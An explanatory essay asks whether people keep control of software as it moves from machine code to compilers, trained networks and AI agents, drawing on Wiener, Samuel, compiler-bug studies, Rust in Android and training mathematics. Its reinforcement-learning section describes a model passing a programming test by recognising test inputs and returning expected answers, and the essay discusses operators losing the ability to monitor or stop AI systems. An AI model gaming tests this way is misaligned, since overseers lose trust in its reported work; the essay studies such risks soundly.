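# Will people stay in control of advanced AI by default? The argument that control weakens as software becomes more abstract

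## What control over software means, and the two views of it

A computer processor carries out a small set of simple operations, such as copying a number from memory, adding two numbers, comparing them, or jumping to another instruction. The first programmers chose these operations one by one. Most people who make software today write in languages that other programs translate into these operations, and a growing number write no code at all. Instead, they describe what they want to an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The agent writes the program, and on larger jobs it directs other agents that write parts of it.

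People disagree about what this growing distance does to human control, and they disagreed about it long before agents existed.

A programmer using machine instructions to write a program that chases a small firm's unpaid invoices has to decide which memory cell holds each amount, which one holds today's date, in what order the processor compares them, and where it jumps when an invoice is late. The work takes weeks and one wrong address can ruin it, but the programmer has chosen every step in the finished program. In 2026, the firm's owner can type two sentences asking an agent for an application that tracks invoices and reminds late payers. The agent soon builds it, making choices the owner may never know about. It chooses the programming language, the database and the screen layout. It also decides what counts as late, how sharply to word the second reminder, whether customers who dispute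 a bill still get reminders, and who can read customers' bank details.

On one view, the owner is as much in control as the programmer was, because software does what people build it and tell it to do, and each new level of abstraction only removes tedious detail. On the opposing view, people hand over choices at each level that they can no longer check, so control is a growing problem.

### From machine code to agents

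The operator of a system is the person or organisation that gives it instructions and ought to be in control of it. The abstraction level of a piece of work is how far those instructions are from the operations the machine carries out. Five levels matter for the dispute.

1. Machine code. The operator writes the processor's own instructions, as numbers or as short codes that stand for them one to one.
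2. Compiled languages. The operator writes formulas, conditions and loops in a language such as C or Rust, and a program known as a compiler turns them into machine code. The compiler settles where values sit in memory and how to order many of the operations, while preserving what the program's text requires.
3. Trained networks. Nobody writes the procedure. Engineers set up a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, and a training program alters those numbers until the outputs fit a body of examples or earn a high score. The engineers choose the examples and the scoring. The behaviour comes out of the adjustment.
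4. Instructions in ordinary language. The operator writes a request in English, or any other human language, to an agent that runs on a trained network. The request leaves gaps, and the agent fills them.
5. Agents directing agents. The operator instructs one agent, which divides the job and instructs others. Most of the instructions that pass through such a system have no human author.

The steps between these levels differ, because a compiler starts from text with an exact meaning and a request in English doesn't have one. The trained network is also unusual because the invoice owner never works at that level. The company that built the model did that work months earlier, and the owner's two sentences would be useless without it. The levels also build on each other. If the agent writes the invoice program in Rust, a compiler still turns the Rust into machine code, as dependably as if a person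 had written it. So a claim that people are losing control of software can be tested only if it specifies which people and which level.

### Being in control

Much of the writing on AI and "loss of control" does not define control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) draws on cybernetics, control engineering and management theory to define it in terms of setting and achieving goals. Operators are in control if they can set attainable goals, change them, and reliably achieve them. Goals that depend on luck do not count, since nobody can reliably win a lottery without cheating. Goals that come true by themselves do not count either, which is why humanity does not control the sunrise. Under this definition, power over a particular object matters only as far as it serves the operator's goals. The paper gives the example of a farmer who cannot cook and so goes hungry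 after a great harvest.

They list four requirements. The operator must be able to set goals and keep changing them, because some goals fail and others turn out to be mistakes. There must be a working control loop of sensing the relevant part of the world, deciding what to do, intervening, and sensing again, as with a thermostat and a heater. The system needs enough different responses to handle the disturbances it meets. Where parts of the system pursue their own goals, those goals must be sufficiently aligned with the operator's, meaning that work towards one helps achieve the other. Alignment matters only where the goals affect each other, so a delivery company has no reason to care that one of its drivers is learning the guitar.

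The invoice owner can easily set goals, but the loop is more doubtful. The owner sees the screen and the money coming in, but not the database or the list of people who can open it. As Chin and colleagues point out, sensing is nearly always partial, and ideally the goal determines what one needs to sense. The owner may need only the bank balance to check that debts are being collected, but it is no use for checking that customers' details are kept private.

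Control therefore comes in degrees, and it depends on who holds it and at what level. A person can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. Chin and colleagues express this with a function *f(g, s)*, where *g* is a goal and *s* is a system for pursuing it. The function equals "yes" when the goal is plausible and the system can reliably attain it. A person is in control of *g* if *f(g, s)* = yes for some available system *s*. Most goals have sub-goals, and a person can control a goal but not one of its sub-goals, or the reverse.

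Controlling every detail of a program is different from controlling its result, and a person can have either without the other. An application's owner may be firmly in control of getting invoices paid without knowing which database the application uses or being able to change it unaided. A machine-code programmer sometimes writes a program that doesn't work as a whole, even though each instruction does exactly what the programmer wrote.

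Full control would be much stronger. It would mean the power to determine, foresee and correct everything a system does, and nobody has that over any system of interest. Chin and colleagues give four reasons why "absolute control", meaning certainty of setting and attaining one's goals, is unattainable: no goal is certain to succeed, no control loop runs without failures, no system can respond to every possible disturbance, and some power passes to whoever runs the parts. Computer scientists have separately proved that no general method can predict the behaviour of every program. If control meant full control, people could not lose control of AI, because they never had it. Chin and colleagues cite a writer who draws this conclusion.

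In practice, people want enough control for their purpose. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep. A delivery company sets the routes and schedule but leaves the steering and unloading to the driver. Giving up control over details can even help. Chin and colleagues borrow the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's idea of a "control paradox", in which tighter control in one place tends to go with weaker control in another. For example, managers who dictate every step to skilled staff may lose the good solution they hired those staff to find.

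These examples are reassuring, perhaps more than they should be. The delivery company can see whether the parcels arrive and offer a bonus for meeting a target, and it has a fair idea of what drivers are like because it has employed many of them. An operator who hands a job to an agent can usually see some of the results. The shepherd's success doesn't show whether the operator also has equivalents of the bonus and the company's experience with drivers, so that question needs separate evidence.

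The question is also about what happens *by default*, that is, without effort beyond ordinary engineering and commercial practice. The default includes the testing, code review, backups, and fixes for customer complaints that software firms already undertake. It excludes a law requiring human sign-off, or a decision to give up a profitable use of AI because nobody can supervise it. The boundary is blurred, and it shifts when customers come to demand a safety measure and it becomes ordinary practice. Someone who expects the market to reward controllable AI can therefore count on a good deal of safety work and still call the outcome a default. But if every remedy that works counts as ordinary practice, the claim that people will stay in control by default is true by definition.

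### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

The journal *Science* published both views in 1960. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had named cybernetics in a book on control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) criticized an attitude he attributed to the man in the street. On this view, nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, so a machine must always be open to human interference and to a change of policy.

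Wiener rejected the attitude entirely, but his argument applies mainly to the inference. He was willing to suppose that people can, in principle, eventually understand the workings of any machine they build. But a machine that works much faster than its operator can finish a task long before anyone understands how it did so, and by then criticism comes too late to control the outcome. He compared the operator to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall.

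Wiener's main example was a checkers program from IBM. A simple game-playing program of the time scored each possible move using fixed numerical weights for factors such as winning a piece or freedom of movement, then played the move with the highest total. The learning version stopped from time to time to review its past games, worked out which weights would have best separated wins from losses, and played on with the new ones. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it played markedly better than the person who had programmed it. Wiener wrote that such machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

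That sentence is true of full control and of little else. The programmer wanted a program that played good checkers and got one. Losing to it was the goal, achieved. (The program was still clumsy in the endgame, Wiener noted, because it applied the same strategy from the first move to the last.)

In Wiener's other, more serious cases, the machine does what it was programmed to do. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles that nobody will buy, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A military machine trained on war games pursues victory as the games define it, and wins on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener argued that automatic programming leaves the designer and operator without an effective understanding of many of the machine's steps and their purpose. The operator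 may be able to switch the machine off but lack the information that would show when to do so. He likened this to ataxia, in which patients with sound muscles cannot stand up because they receive no signal of where their limbs are. In the terms of Chin and colleagues, sensing has failed but intervention still works.

The bottle factory is an invented case, and a sceptic can fairly object that any real owner would look in the warehouse, since businesses ordinarily count their stock. The example shows that a system can obey its owner without being under the owner's control, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

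Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will, and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Pessimists Archive's essay *The Original AI Doomer* quotes the same sentence with the words "Wiener to the contrary". Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to show are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. He wrote that anyone who thought otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

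Samuel's reply is weakest on subsidiary intentions. He wrote the rules by which his program revised its weights, but he did not choose the resulting weights, and he could not beat the program. A choice can follow strictly from a person's instructions and still be one that the person did not foresee, would not have made, and has no time to correct. Samuel was right about where the machine's behaviour comes from, but Wiener was asking who could foresee it and stop it, and knowing the behaviour's origin does little to answer that question.

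Others in the field soon grew impatient with the slogan. The British mathematician I. J. Good had often heard at computing symposia that a computer does only what it is programmed to do, unless it breaks down. Good (1962) thought this was useful for explaining existing computers to beginners, but was becoming less convincing now that programs played draughts and proved elementary theorems. An article in Creative Computing (1977), a magazine for hobbyists, argued that programmers could not accurately predict an intelligent program's behaviour, because it would depend heavily on the program's task and on clues from its surroundings.

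Samuel (1962) maintained his position in *Artificial Intelligence*, calling the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and describing its aim as finding machine methods for problems that people should in fairness delegate. Nearly two decades later, he drafted comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani on an older paper by Wiener. Samuel (1981) conceded that computers had entered fields that Wiener had thought closed to them, but held that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified". He wrote that people who followed Wiener were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

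Samuel's look back at the record deserves some weight. Twenty years of spreading automation had done a great deal of good, and operators had not lost control of their machines as the sorcerer's apprentice in Wiener's allusion lost control of his brooms. But people had written nearly all of the software of those years line by line. Samuel's remark about man's failings also changes the subject from control to blame. If the bottle factory's owner gave a foolish instruction, the owner would be at fault but would still go bankrupt.

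The investor Marc Andreessen took a position similar to Samuel's in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published in June 2023 on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z. He wrote that AI is "a computer program like any other" and that people own and control it as they do any other technology. He argued that AI has no goals or wants because it is not alive, and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will. He called the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a category error.

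Chin and colleagues are willing to treat an AI system as setting goals if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed. Their account does not depend on whether the system is alive or has a will, and it leaves consciousness aside. A person can also lose control without an AI gaining any. For example, a court overwhelmed by forged evidence made with AI has lost some of its ability to reach sound verdicts, even though no AI has taken over the judge's role. Owning every line of the invoice application does not settle whether its owner controls it.

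Andreessen also fairly challenged people who worry about AI: "What is the testable hypothesis?" He was talking about extinction. The worry that abstraction weakens control is more modest, so it is easier to break into testable claims.

### The argument from abstraction and its rival

The case for thinking that control weakens runs as follows.

1. Each new level hands over choices that a person used to make.
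2. Some of those choices matter to what the operator wants to achieve.
3. The operator cannot check all of them, or correct all the bad ones in time.
4. New levels keep arriving and systems keep growing more capable, so operators hand over more choices, and weightier ones.
5. Therefore the operator's control weakens by default.

Hardly anyone disputes that people hand choices over to software as it becomes more abstract. Whether those choices matter depends on their level of abstraction. The firm is unaffected by which memory cell holds the date, but the meaning of "late" determines which customers get an unpleasant letter.

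An operator who cannot check every choice lacks full control, as was already the case when programs were short enough to read in an afternoon, but may still have sufficient control. To show that control is insufficient, the argument must also establish that the operator misses enough bad choices among those that matter, for long enough, to put the goal at risk. Wiener's two mechanisms, speed and lost understanding, are reasons to expect this but not measurements of it.

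Growth in an agent's capability can strengthen control as well as weaken it. A more capable agent takes on larger jobs, and so makes more decisions that nobody reviews. But it may also be better at guessing what its owner meant by a vague word such as "late", and may ask when it is unsure. Tools for checking agents can improve as the agents do. For control to weaken, the importance of what people hand over has to grow faster than the agents' reliability and the reach of the checking combined.

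The rival argument starts from the same handing over of choices.

1. A person has only so much attention, and attention spent on memory cells is not available for anything else.
2. Most of the choices that a new level takes over are ones about which the operator has no preference, or which the operator would make worse.
3. Operators can judge a result without having made the choices behind it, and can ask for a change if it is wrong.
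4. Freed from the detail, they can pursue goals that used to be out of reach, and can change course more cheaply when a goal proves mistaken.
5. Therefore each level gives people more command of results.

This is a serious argument, and defining control as setting and getting goals supports it. Before agents, an owner who could neither program nor afford a programmer had no control over what the firm's software did, because the firm could not get that software written. Chin and colleagues observe that extra capacity also changes the goals themselves, since it becomes plausible to try things that nobody would sensibly have attempted before. Quick revision helps too, because an owner who dislikes the second reminder can have it rewritten within minutes, while a machine-code programmer might have put up with it for a year.

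The rival argument's weakest step is the claim that operators can judge results, because they can judge only the results they see. If the software sends a rude reminder, an angry customer calls. But a file of bank details that strangers can open looks the same on the owner's screen as a secure one, until somebody steals it. The argument is strongest where bad choices are noticed early and are easy to undo, and much weaker where they stay hidden or do lasting harm. Chin and colleagues also say explicitly that a company that gives its drivers more discretion gains flexibility but adds a source of misalignment.

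Both conclusions can be true of the same operator, because a new level of abstraction may add many goals to those the operator can set and reliably achieve, while removing others. The goals most likely to be lost are negative ones, such as that no customer's data ever reaches an outsider. These depend on every choice in the system, and a good result on the screen is little evidence that they have been met. The machine-code programmer, whose program ran on one computer with no network, could achieve that particular goal with almost no effort.

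Counting the goals gained and lost would not settle the dispute, because some matter much more than others. The ability to give a new instruction or an order to stop, and have it take effect in time, is one of these goals and supports most of the others. It lets an operator repair many other losses after noticing them. An operator who loses it is left with whatever goals the system already had.

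## Compilers and other layers that people wrote

Compilers are the best evidence that people can hand over many choices to software and stay in control. Programmers have relied on them since the 1950s, and hardly anyone reads the machine code they produce. If abstraction weakened control just by hiding details, it should be easy to find programmers losing control because of compilers.

### One line of C

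Suppose a programmer writes the invoice program in C, a compiled language from the early 1970s that operating systems still depend on. One line counts the late invoices:

`if (today - due > 30) late = late + 1;`

The names `today` and `due` stand for dates, stored as whole numbers of days, and `late` is the running count. The compiler splits the text into names, numbers and symbols and checks that they form a legal statement. It then builds a tree, with the condition on one branch and the action on another. After looking up the type of each name, it picks whole-number arithmetic. It rewrites the tree as a list of very simple steps, which it reorders and shortens where its rules permit. Last, it assigns each value to a register, one of the few storage slots inside the processor, and writes out the instructions. For an ordinary PC they might be these:

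```
mov  eax, edi    copy today's date, since later invoices need it
sub  eax, esi    subtract the due date
cmp  eax, 30     compare the difference with 30
jle  next        if it is 30 or less, skip the next instruction
add  edx, 1      add 1 to the count
```

With other settings, the same compiler may produce no jump. It can turn the result of the comparison into a 1 or a 0 and add that to the count every time, which is often faster. If nothing later in the program uses the count, the compiler can drop the line.

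| What the compiler settles | What C still guarantees |
|---|---|
| Which register or memory cell holds each value | The value is the one that the program's text defines |
| The order of the instructions | Visible effects, such as printing, come in the order the text requires |
| Where variables sit in memory | Separate variables never overlap, and the items of an array stay side by side |
| Whether a line produces any instructions | The results are the same as if the processor had followed the line literally |

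The right-hand column depends on an exact definition of what a program means. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) defines the meaning of a C program as the sequence of side effects it performs, such as the values it prints. A compiler has to preserve that sequence and may change anything else. The programmer's text is therefore both an instruction to the compiler and a specification, a statement of what the program must do that is exact enough to check the machine code against.

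The billing firm loses nothing it cares about by using a compiler. The same line of code works on a phone and a server, even though their processors use different instructions. A programmer who distrusts the result can have the compiler print its instructions, turn off its optimizations, or write a critical passage by hand. Compilers also gave some control over software to people who had none before. Fortran, IBM's compiled language of the 1950s, let many scientists use a computer without hiring a programmer.

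Serb and Prodromakis (2019) point out in *A system of different layers of abstraction for artificial intelligence* that a good layer can shut out uncertainty from below as well as hide detail. A full electrical model of a single transistor can have more than 300 parameters, and the transistor's behaviour shifts with temperature, supply voltage and manufacturing variation. Chip designers run transistors in a way that makes them act almost like simple switches. They can then describe a logic gate, a small group of transistors, with a table of inputs and outputs and a list of delays. Someone who designs with gates has more control over the result than someone who works with raw transistors. However, Serb and Prodromakis also note that pushing complicated functions down into the lower layers makes a system more opaque and leaves less room to adjust it.

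### Leaks, gaps and a back door

The best-known objection is the programmer Joel Spolsky's *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), which argues that every non-trivial abstraction sometimes fails to hide what lies under it. In SQL, a language for querying databases, programmers describe the records they want and leave the steps to the database. But some queries run thousands of times slower than others that are logically equivalent, and then the programmer has to study the steps. Spolsky concluded that abstractions save time working but not time learning, so becoming a proficient programmer gets harder as the tools improve.

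Most of these examples involve slowness or an open breakdown, which people notice, and a slow query still returns the right records. A more worrying case involves a company that keeps its users' files on a network drive, including, for some users, a file that forwards their email elsewhere. If the drive's server goes down while mail is arriving, the mail system finds no forwarding file and doesn't forward the messages, even though each layer is reasonable on its own.

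Other programmers thought the law too sweeping. Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* includes the objection that software for arithmetic on very large numbers gives the same answers whatever multiplication the processor has built in. A more useful reply is the blog post *Leaky Abstractions* (2002), published in the same month as Spolsky's essay. It treats an abstraction as an idea, like a specification, which cannot itself fail. Either the implementation is wrong because it doesn't conform to the abstraction, or it conforms and people still don't get what they wanted because they picked the wrong abstraction. These faults need different remedies, and C has had both kinds of fault.

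The invoice line contains an example of the wrong abstraction. Suppose the programmer marks invoices that have no due date by storing the lowest number that fits in 32 bits, about minus 2.1 billion. Subtracting that from today's date gives a result too large for 32 bits. The 1999 standard for C leaves this case undefined, along with 190 other kinds. "Undefined" means the standard requires nothing of the program from then on, so compiler writers can use shortcuts that are valid only if the case never arises. Yang and colleagues report that recent versions of three major compilers treated "x + 1 is greater than x" as always true, yet computed the largest whole number they could store plus one as the smallest.

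In 2009 such a shortcut created a security flaw in Linux. A network driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system, used a pointer, a variable that holds a memory address. The driver read a value through the pointer before checking whether the pointer was null, meaning that it pointed to nothing. C does not define what happens when a program reads through a null pointer. A commenter on Arch Linux's *Null pointer dereference vulnerability in tun_chr_poll()* (2009) explained that, because the read came before the check, the compiler GCC treated the check as redundant and removed it. CIRCL's *CVE-2009-1897* (2009), the official record of the flaw, states that local users could exploit it to gain privileges on the machine.

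GCC had followed the rules of C when it removed the programmer's safety check from the finished kernel, because the standard did not require it to keep the check in the one case where it mattered. GCC already had an option to keep such checks, but the people who built the vulnerable kernels had left it off. The compiler did not warn them either. Todd Sabin (2009), in *Linux 2.6.30+/SELinux/RHEL5 test kernel 0day*, asked why GCC couldn't issue a warning if it could work out that a check looked useless. Something similar happened with Google's Native Client, a system for running untrusted code safely. Yang and colleagues recount that a routine cleanup of its code introduced an undefined operation, and the compiler then turned a security check into an instruction that does nothing.

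These mistakes were accidental, but people can also tamper with a compiler deliberately. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed that a compiler can insert a back door into a program it translates without leaving any trace in the source code. He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," and added that such tampering is harder to detect at lower levels of software.

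Taken literally, that moral requires full control and so rules out trusting almost any software, because nobody creates their own compiler, processor and everything between. The more practical lesson is that reading the code at one level doesn't show what the level below does. The attack also needs a malicious person, so control passes to another human rather than to the machine. A note in an annotated edition of Thompson's lecture points to a countermeasure developed in a doctoral dissertation.

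### How faithfully compilers translate

Rules do not help if the compiler breaks them. To find out how often that happens, Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah built Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. Each program has only one correct output, because it avoids all 191 undefined cases and its output doesn't depend on choices that C leaves to the compiler, such as the order in which it works out a function's inputs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared a number that each version printed at the end. If one version printed a different number from the majority, they suspected a bug in its compiler.

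In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used compiler. Every compiler they tested, including several that engineers routinely use for safety-critical equipment, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One copy of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, got a comparison between 1 and 255 wrong. Of the bugs in GCC and LLVM, 23 appeared even with the optimiser turned off (the optimiser is the part of a compiler that finds shortcuts). Compiler bugs also matter for the objection about large-number arithmetic. Yang and colleagues quote a statement on the website of GMP, a library for such arithmetic, that most problems with building the library were due to compilers.

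Csmith deliberately produces strange programs, so its failure rates exaggerate what working programmers meet. LLVM's rate of wrong-code errors on a million random programs also fell, from 7.5% in version 2.4 to 0.0002% in version 2.8. Some of that improvement came from fixing bugs that Csmith had found, so the test was not fully independent of the fixes. Still, the episode shows that people were correcting the compiler's errors. LLVM's developers often fixed a reported bug within hours and usually within a week.

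The exception was CompCert, a C compiler whose developers wrote its central parts together with a computer-checked proof that each transformation preserves the program's meaning. Csmith at first found wrong-code errors in CompCert too. Six bugs were in the front end, the part that reads the C text, which the proof did not cover. Two more arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted the limit on how large a number fits in a certain instruction. The assembler, which turns instructions into their final numeric form, caught those errors. After the main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end, the researchers used about six years of processor time to test the version then under development and found no wrong-code errors. It had none of the middle-stage errors they had found in every other compiler.

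That result supports the default view more strongly than any other in this area, because it shows a translation that people can trust without reading its output. The remaining risk is in the descriptions that the proof connects. The proof did not help when the description of the processor left something out, and Yang and colleagues warn that descriptions of a compiler's source and target languages are complicated and easy to get wrong.

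### Languages that remove dangerous choices

C lets a program read or write almost any memory address it can compute. If a programmer forgets to check the length of a message, the program may write past the end of the space set aside for the message and overwrite other memory. Attackers routinely exploit such errors. A memory-safe language restricts this access. In Rust, for example, the compiler rejects many programs that could misuse memory and adds runtime checks to others. Programmers can still write risky code, but they have to put it inside a block marked "unsafe".

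Google has been switching from C and C++ to Rust for new parts of Android, its phone operating system. Android had 223 vulnerabilities due to memory errors in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), Google's own account, reports that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025, against an industry norm of about 70%.

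Vander Stoep also compares the languages directly. Google found one potential memory vulnerability in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. A rate based on one case is uncertain, and researchers have had far longer to search the old code. But even if the Rust code contained five more undiscovered flaws of this kind, its rate would be 1.2 per million lines, still about 800 times lower than the C and C++ figure.

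The one case was a near-miss in CrabbyAVIF, in a section written in unsafe Rust. Unsafe Rust makes up about 4% of Android's Rust code. Google fixed the error before any public release. Even if Google had missed it, Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to running programs, would have turned the error into a crash rather than a silent corruption.

At Google, changes written in Rust, which is safer than C++, spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and engineers had to withdraw medium and large ones about a quarter as often. This matters for the claim that people stay in control by default, because a company can adopt a safer tool out of self-interest if the tool also saves time. Still, this safer default took some four decades to arrive after C.

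Rust's higher level of abstraction made it much easier to ensure that no stray write ever corrupts memory, even though negative goals like this one looked like the easiest to lose as systems grow. This worked because Rust's designers could state the goal exactly and give the compiler rules for enforcing it. The compiler has no such rules for keeping outsiders from seeing a customer's bank details. A program in flawless Rust can still show every customer's details to anyone who asks, and most of Android's remaining vulnerabilities have causes other than memory errors.

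Memory errors also persist. The Hacker News' *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE* (2026) reports that Google fixed 85 more flaws in Android in December 2026, two of which could have let an attacker run code on a phone without its user doing anything. RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026), a blog post that draws on that report, describes both as memory errors, one in a video decoder and one in the system that carries phone calls. Google had no reports of anyone exploiting them.

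### Three conditions for keeping control

The successes and failures of these layers suggest that an operator who moves to a higher level keeps control for a given purpose if three conditions hold.

1. **Specification.** What the operator writes, together with the rules of the language, settles every result that matters for the purpose.
2. **Faithful translation.** The step to the lower level preserves everything that the specification requires.
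3. **Inspection and correction.** Somebody acting for the operator can find out what the lower level really does, and can put it right before the harm is too great.

The Linux flaw was a failure of specification, since GCC did nothing that C forbids. The wrong comparison on Ubuntu was a failure of translation, since the standard left no doubt about the answer. Thompson's back door defeats inspection by people who read only the source. Meeting one condition well can make up for meeting another poorly. For example, few users of CompCert need to read its output, and a programmer who can test thoroughly may get by with a buggy compiler.

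The operator does not have to do the inspection personally. The invoice firm's owner could never repair LLVM, but LLVM's developers repair it for everyone who uses it. Millions of programs pass through the same few compilers, so an error tends to affect many people, some of whom complain, and one repair fixes it for all of them. An application that an agent builds for a single firm has no users elsewhere to report its errors.

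The condition on specification is harder to meet outside programming languages. Jakubovic, Edwards and Petricek (2023) observe that people often specify a language formally, separately from any implementation, whereas whole systems are hard to specify formally and the implementation often serves as the definition. An invoice program's actual behavior, for example, may be the only full statement of what it should do, and this was already the case long before agents wrote any code.

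### Whether AI is one more compiler

In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas argued that nobody could build trustworthy software for the proposed American missile-defence system. He also observed, in a remark that supports the default view, that "automatic programming" had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than the one then available. A paper from the 1940s concluded that automatic programming was feasible, but the term then meant a machine that would punch the right holes in a paper tape when the programmer typed a short code such as CLA. Later, people used it for Fortran and similar languages. If the pattern holds, an agent is the next compiler, English is the next programming language, and today's worries about control will come to look quaint.

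The remark fits every system that Parnas was describing. In all of them, rules that people wrote determine which outputs are correct. An AI model's output isn't governed by such rules, so there may be no standard by which it is wrong. Randomness has little to do with this difference. Engineers can make a model's output much more repeatable by removing the random element in how it picks words, and two good compilers can turn the same line of C into different instructions. Csmith could expose faulty compilers only because a test program had to print the same number whichever correct compiler built it. Two agents given the invoice owner's two sentences may return programs that differ on which customers are late. Comparing the programs can't show which one is faulty, because the request didn't specify when a customer counts as late.

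Parnas made a related distinction. Writing the input is still programming if it describes a procedure, but if it states only the desired result, Parnas expected the resulting programs to be woefully inefficient. Agents now turn such requests into useful software every day, so that forecast is out of date. Parnas's argument about specifications has held up better. People make mistakes in specifications just as they do in programs, and when nobody has the information to write a specification they can trust, automatic programming does not supply it.

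So the remark applies to part of what agents do. When an agent writes Rust, the compiler still rejects many memory errors. When an operator supplies an exact standard, such as a set of tests or an existing program to reproduce, as in the 2026 rewrite of the software project Bun, people can check an agent's work somewhat as they check a compiler's, though without a proof like CompCert's. Most requests come with no such standard, and somebody would have to write one first. For the invoice program, that means deciding what counts as late and who may read the bank details, which are among the choices the owner had left to the agent.

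## Trained networks: behaviour that nobody wrote

To make the neural network inside an AI agent, developers choose data and a way of scoring, and a search finds numbers that score well on that data. Nobody writes the network's behaviour as text, the way a programmer writes the code that a compiler translates. The question at this level is how much control the developers have.

### How training works

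Engineers call a network's adjustable numbers its parameters or weights. The network turns an input, such as the text of a conversation, into an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. Developers also need an objective, a second formula that scores the quality of the outputs with a single number. Often this number is a loss, which grows as the outputs move away from the right answers. Training repeats four steps many times.

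1. The training program runs a batch of examples through the network.
2. It computes the loss, *L*, from the outputs.
3. For each parameter, it works out how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient, ∇*L*.
4. It moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

With θ standing for all the parameters together and η for the size of the step, the update is

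θ ← θ − η ∇*L*(θ)

Developers of large language models go through this in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but follows instructions unreliably. Further training on good answers, and on people's ratings of answers, makes it more responsive. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. There is no right answer to copy, so the update makes high-scoring attempts more probable. Its simplest form is

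θ ← θ + η *R* ∇log *p*(*y*)

where *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model gave to the attempt *y*, and *R* is the score. Nothing in the formula depends on how the attempt earned its score. If a model passes a programming test by recognising the test's inputs and returning the expected answers, and the scorer misses the trick, the update strengthens the trick exactly as it would strengthen an honest solution.

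### Two functions that fit the same examples

Suppose the billing firm trains a tiny network to score how stern a reminder should be, from 0 (friendly) upwards. Its inputs are *a*, the time overdue in units of ten days, and *b*, the number of reminders already sent. The training examples come from the firm's records, and its clerk always sent a reminder every ten days.

| Days overdue | *a* | *b* | Sternness the clerk chose |
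|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The network computes *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*, and the loss is the average squared difference between its output and the clerk's choice. If both weights start at 0, every output is 0 and the loss is 14/3, or about 4.67. The slope of the loss for each weight is −28/3, or about −9.33. With a step size of 0.05, both weights rise to 0.467 and the loss drops to 0.02. Within a few more steps, both weights are very close to 0.5 and the loss is almost 0.

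However, any pair of weights that adds up to 1 would fit the records equally well. Weights of 1 and 0 use only the days overdue, and weights of 0 and 1 use only the number of reminders, but both give the same sternness for every customer in the records. If the email system fails and a customer reaches 60 days overdue without having heard from the firm, the first pair gives a sternness of 6, the second gives 0, and the trained network gives 3. The clerk would presumably have sent a friendly note, but the records contain no customer like this one.

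Here, the starting values determine which pair of weights training produces. Because *a* and *b* are equal in every example, the two weights always get the same correction, so the gap between them never changes. If the weights start at 0.8 and 0, they end at 0.9 and 0.1, and the customer gets a letter of sternness 5.4. Developers usually set the starting values at random.

One more example would fix this, if somebody thought of it. If the clerk had once written a friendly note to a customer in that position, only the weights 0 and 1 would fit. A large network has billions of weights and receives inputs of every kind, so its developers cannot list the cases that their data leaves open. In practice, large networks handle new inputs much better than this toy example might suggest. Agents do build working invoice programs that appear nowhere in their training data, and people who think that control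 holds up can fairly cite this. But engineers discovered this ability by trying, and they cannot derive it from rules they wrote. Wolfram writes in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that people know a great deal about how to build networks but have no "scientific big picture" of what happens inside them.

### What becomes of the three conditions

Training only partly meets the condition on specification. The data and the objective define what counts as a good output for the training examples, but not for other inputs. The C standard also leaves some cases undefined, but it lists them, and a careful programmer can avoid all 191.

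It is hard even to define a faithful translation. Gradient descent, the procedure above, lowers the average error over many examples, so training can work as intended and still produce a network that gets some of them wrong.

So developers have to rely mostly on inspection and correction. They can try the model on new inputs before and after release. Like LLVM's developers, they have millions of users, some of whom complain, and one repair reaches everybody. But an LLVM developer can find the faulty lines and change only those. The developer of a network adds examples or alters the scoring and trains it again, which changes a great many weights and possibly behaviour that nobody complained about.

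### Grown rather than designed

*AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* is a short memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to the AI race. Its main claim is that automated processes "grow" modern AIs, whereas people design and code ordinary software. When something goes wrong, developers patch the symptom by trial and error, with little insight into the cause.

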